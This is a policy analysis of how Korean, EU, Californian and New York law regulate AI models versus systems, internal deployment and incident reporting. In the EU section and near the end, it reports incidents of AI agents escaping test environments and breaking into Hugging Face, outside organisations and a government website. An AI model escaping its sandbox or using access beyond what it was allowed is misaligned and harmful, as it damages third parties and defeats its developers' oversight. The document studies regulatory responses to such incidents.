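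When a person should step in is mostly a question about the system. At the November seminar that 김 reported on, Jeong Jun-hwa of Korea's National Assembly Research Service said that checking an agent's work afterwards may be too late. But approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. He wants companies to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. B and the clinic can decide this for prescriptions, but A cannot decide it for every product built on its model.

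A law that regulates only systems is also hard to apply to agents, because it may be unclear where the system ends. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one AI system calls on others, changes the code they depend on and starts training runs that alter later models. They point out that no single check, such as a filter or a yearly audit, catches the combined risk. This worsens the existing problem of counting a system's compute under Article 32. If an agent can call on a different model tomorrow, the set of models in the system changes, and the system's total compute may change too. A model is easier to identify, at least until someone trains it further.

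### Models that stay inside the developer

Many EU duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market. Kwon and Casper trace this to the rules for ordinary products, which assume that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers' use. AI developers do not always work in that order. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company may also keep its most capable model internal permanently and use it to develop the next one.

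The gap matters because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a company. Customers report faults in products and researchers test them, but neither group can examine a model it has no access to. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must submit trial plans before testing begins.

Regulating models does not by itself bring unreleased AI under the law. A law could regulate models only once they go on sale, or it could regulate systems and include those that a company runs for its own staff. The EU's rules cover some models before they are released, or even if they never are, but the Act also exempts research and testing, and the extent of that exemption is now in dispute.

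### The EU inquiries

The dispute concerns two incidents from summer 2026. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

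Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027 (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

The companies could rely on two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that both incidents happened during tests. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's own technical report also supports the company's case, because it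 found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role.

Article 2(6) looks like the weaker defence. Kwon and Casper read it as a narrow exception because of the words "sole purpose". A company that tests a model to decide whether to sell it, or to improve one it already sells, has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one.

Article 2(8) is more difficult, because a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model is close to what it describes. The Commission interprets everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the internal model shared its pre-training run with a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the test took place after the model reached the market. That argument would fail if the internal model came from a separate run.

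Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not cover an agent that escaped by accident and reached real companies, although such an escape has some of the same effects.

Another possible argument is that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter raised with Bloomberg. The Commission could then examine how a company prepared its tests without treating every failed experiment as an offence. It would still have to decide whether the tested model was already covered by the duty to assess risk.

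Even if the exemption does not apply, the Act covers only cases with some connection to the EU. Pistillo regards the coverage of internal use as an open question and lists several possible connections for AI systems. The provider may put a system into service for its own use, a company that uses the system may be located in the EU, or people may use the system's output there. If an agent in California broke into a server in Paris, the Commission could argue that the agent's output had reached the EU, though "used" is an odd word for the effect of a break-in. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, which could matter for this argument.

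The exemption is most convincing for a short test of a new model that nobody uses for other work. It is much less convincing if the company's engineers have relied on the model for months, because they are then operating it, even if the company still calls the work research. A clearer law could apply the duties once a developer first uses a model for regular work or gives it access to important systems, whether or not the developer plans to sell it.

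Incident reporting has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about it. The Act defines serious incidents largely by the harm they cause, so an agent leaving its test environment without doing damage might not count, although regulators could learn a lot from it.

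### Does Korea's "entire life cycle" reach further?

Article 32 of the Korean Act may cover some internal models more clearly than EU law does. In Park's translation, the duty to manage risks applies "throughout the entire AI lifecycle". The article has no exemption for research and does not mention placing anything on the market.

A company that has never provided AI to anyone could still argue that it is not an operator, but a company that already sells a chatbot in Korea built on its own model could not, since the chatbot makes it an AI developer. Article 32 applies to "an AI system" above the compute threshold and does not require the operator to be providing that system. Read literally, it could cover a new model that the company is still testing.

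The word "system" causes many problems elsewhere in Article 32, but it helps here because an agent in a test environment has software and tools around the model and produces results.

This reading has several limits. The Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, which a closed test in California would not normally do. The system must also meet the decree's condition on broad and serious risk. And MSIT may decide that "life cycle" means the life cycle of a product being prepared for the market.

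The draft Notice would also affect test incidents. As BSA quotes it, a safety accident is a case in which a malfunction "or a similar cause" realises a risk to life, body or fundamental rights, or causes serious harm to public safety. BSA complains that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy and property. A developer might therefore have to notify MSIT within 24 hours if an agent broke into a company during a test and exposed personal data. The definition BSA quotes makes no exception for tests, whereas California's law treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

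BSA warns that a broad definition could lead operators to assess fewer risks so that they have fewer accidents to report. This is plausible for minor errors, but an agent breaking into another organisation is serious enough to justify a separate reporting rule, even if nobody is hurt.

### Regulating the developer

A law can also apply to the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would single out the largest developers, for instance by their spending on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies manage risk. Regulators could still use this spending to identify the companies working on the most advanced AI, even if training compute became a poorer guide. The duties could also cover security, internal use and testing, even before a particular model goes on sale.

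California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models, including how they use their own models internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) identifies these developers by training compute and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and companies have begun to register under it. The table compares these laws with the EU and Korean rules.

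| Law | Use inside the developer | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered for models with systemic risk, in the Commission's view, but the research exemption is in dispute | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Covered expressly | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered expressly | 72 hours |
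| Korea's Article 32 | Not mentioned, but possibly covered by "entire AI lifecycle" | 24 hours for the first notification, under the draft Notice |

Australia may go further. ZDNet Korea reports that its government plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies that want to do business there, and to create a dedicated regulator. In September 2026, OpenAI told the government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government found the information it received at the time inadequate.

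Kwon and Casper show that naming the developer leaves some problems unsolved. The Californian and New York laws depend on undefined terms such as "extensively". Developers report on their internal use every quarter, but they give the authorities summaries of the risks rather than the underlying test data, and nobody independent verifies the summaries. New York's register will identify the companies without showing which systems they run internally.

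A company's size is also an imperfect sign of danger. A threshold based on revenue or spending would miss a small company that distils a capable model or removes the safeguards from open weights. A large group could stay below the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, unless the law counts the whole group, as the EU does when it decides who supervises a chatbot.

Regulating the developer also does little to regulate B's product. SB 53 can require A to assess its own use of a model, but it does not determine whether B's medical agent needs a doctor's approval. The approach is therefore better suited to replacing the rules for models than the rules for systems.

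### The Korean review

Korea began planning changes to the AI Basic Act before it took effect. In Park's translation, Item 34 of the National AI Action Plan criticises the Act's regulatory provisions and the draft rules under it for lacking "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". The national AI strategy committee had considered delaying the Act, but settled on what the plan calls a second-best approach of letting it take effect and then identifying what needed to change.

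Item 34 gives MSIT two lists of tasks. For the decree and guidelines, the ministry should, among other things:

- exclude general-purpose models explicitly from high-impact AI;
- determine who is responsible after someone materially modifies a system;
- adjust the duties for open-weight models where it is possible to identify the company that deploys them;
- reduce the burden on AI-using business operators and simplify record-keeping and reporting.

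In the Act itself, MSIT should change the protected group from users to affected persons and improve the transparency rules. It should also divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, and clarify how far a developer's responsibility extends to later uses. This would address Park's criticism that the Act does not separate these roles.

The lists do not mention the compute threshold or whether Article 32 should apply to models, but they could still lead Korean law to distinguish models from systems. To exclude general-purpose models from high-impact AI, MSIT would have to define a model and explain how it differs from a high-impact system built on it. It could then use the same definition for Article 32. The task on open weights could also affect a firm in Busan that hosts a Chinese model, because MSIT can identify the firm more easily than it can supervise the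 model's developer.

The working group that MSIT launched in March 2026 has a more direct role. It brings together academics, industry associations and civil society organisations. BSA expects the group to consider the choice between models and systems, whether training compute is still the right criterion for Article 32, and which companies should carry the duties. When MSIT announced the group, it acknowledged that some of the opinions it had received required further consultation or changes to the Act and its decree.

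BSA argues that the Article 32 duties should attach to models because the article focuses on training compute. That reasoning is sound, and the change would remove the problems of adding up compute across models and assessing the same model in many products.

But the change could leave a gap for agents. If Article 32 covered only models, it would not cover B's permissions and approval steps. The high-impact rules would cover some medical and hiring agents, but not a general-purpose agent that writes code and has access to a company's servers, unless it was used in one of the listed fields. Korea would need a separate duty for operators of such agents, perhaps limited to controlling the agents' permissions, having a way to stop them, and reporting to the developer.

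Park, by contrast, wants Korea to rely more on sector-specific rules and international standards, and to concentrate on how AI increases existing risks instead of "trying to regulate the technology itself". He also argues that when a developer loses control over later uses, the law should assign responsibility to whoever can prevent the problem at the least cost. For a flaw in the weights, that will usually be the developer, so his principle supports some regulation of models even though he prefers to regulate uses. He does not propose a replacement for the compute threshold.

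Civil society groups had considerable influence on the original Act. Park writes that MSIT followed the EU's example partly because it had to convince activist organisations and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards. Moving Article 32 from systems to models would do little for the patients and job applicants whom the Act mostly leaves out. The plan to protect affected persons would matter more to them, and reformers could adopt it whether Article 32 regulated models or systems.

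On 16 November 2026, the day of the seminar that 김 reported on, ZDNet Korea summed up the government's aim in a headline as supplementing the Act to support business innovation. That aim fits the plan to reduce the burden on companies that build on other companies' AI, but it does not favour regulating models over systems, or the reverse.

The amendment bills described earlier, on domestic agents and on marking AI output, deal with other parts of the Act, but the drafting that began in September could still change Article 32. If MSIT issues the Notice first, developers may have to prepare reports under one definition of the regulated AI and then revise them under another.
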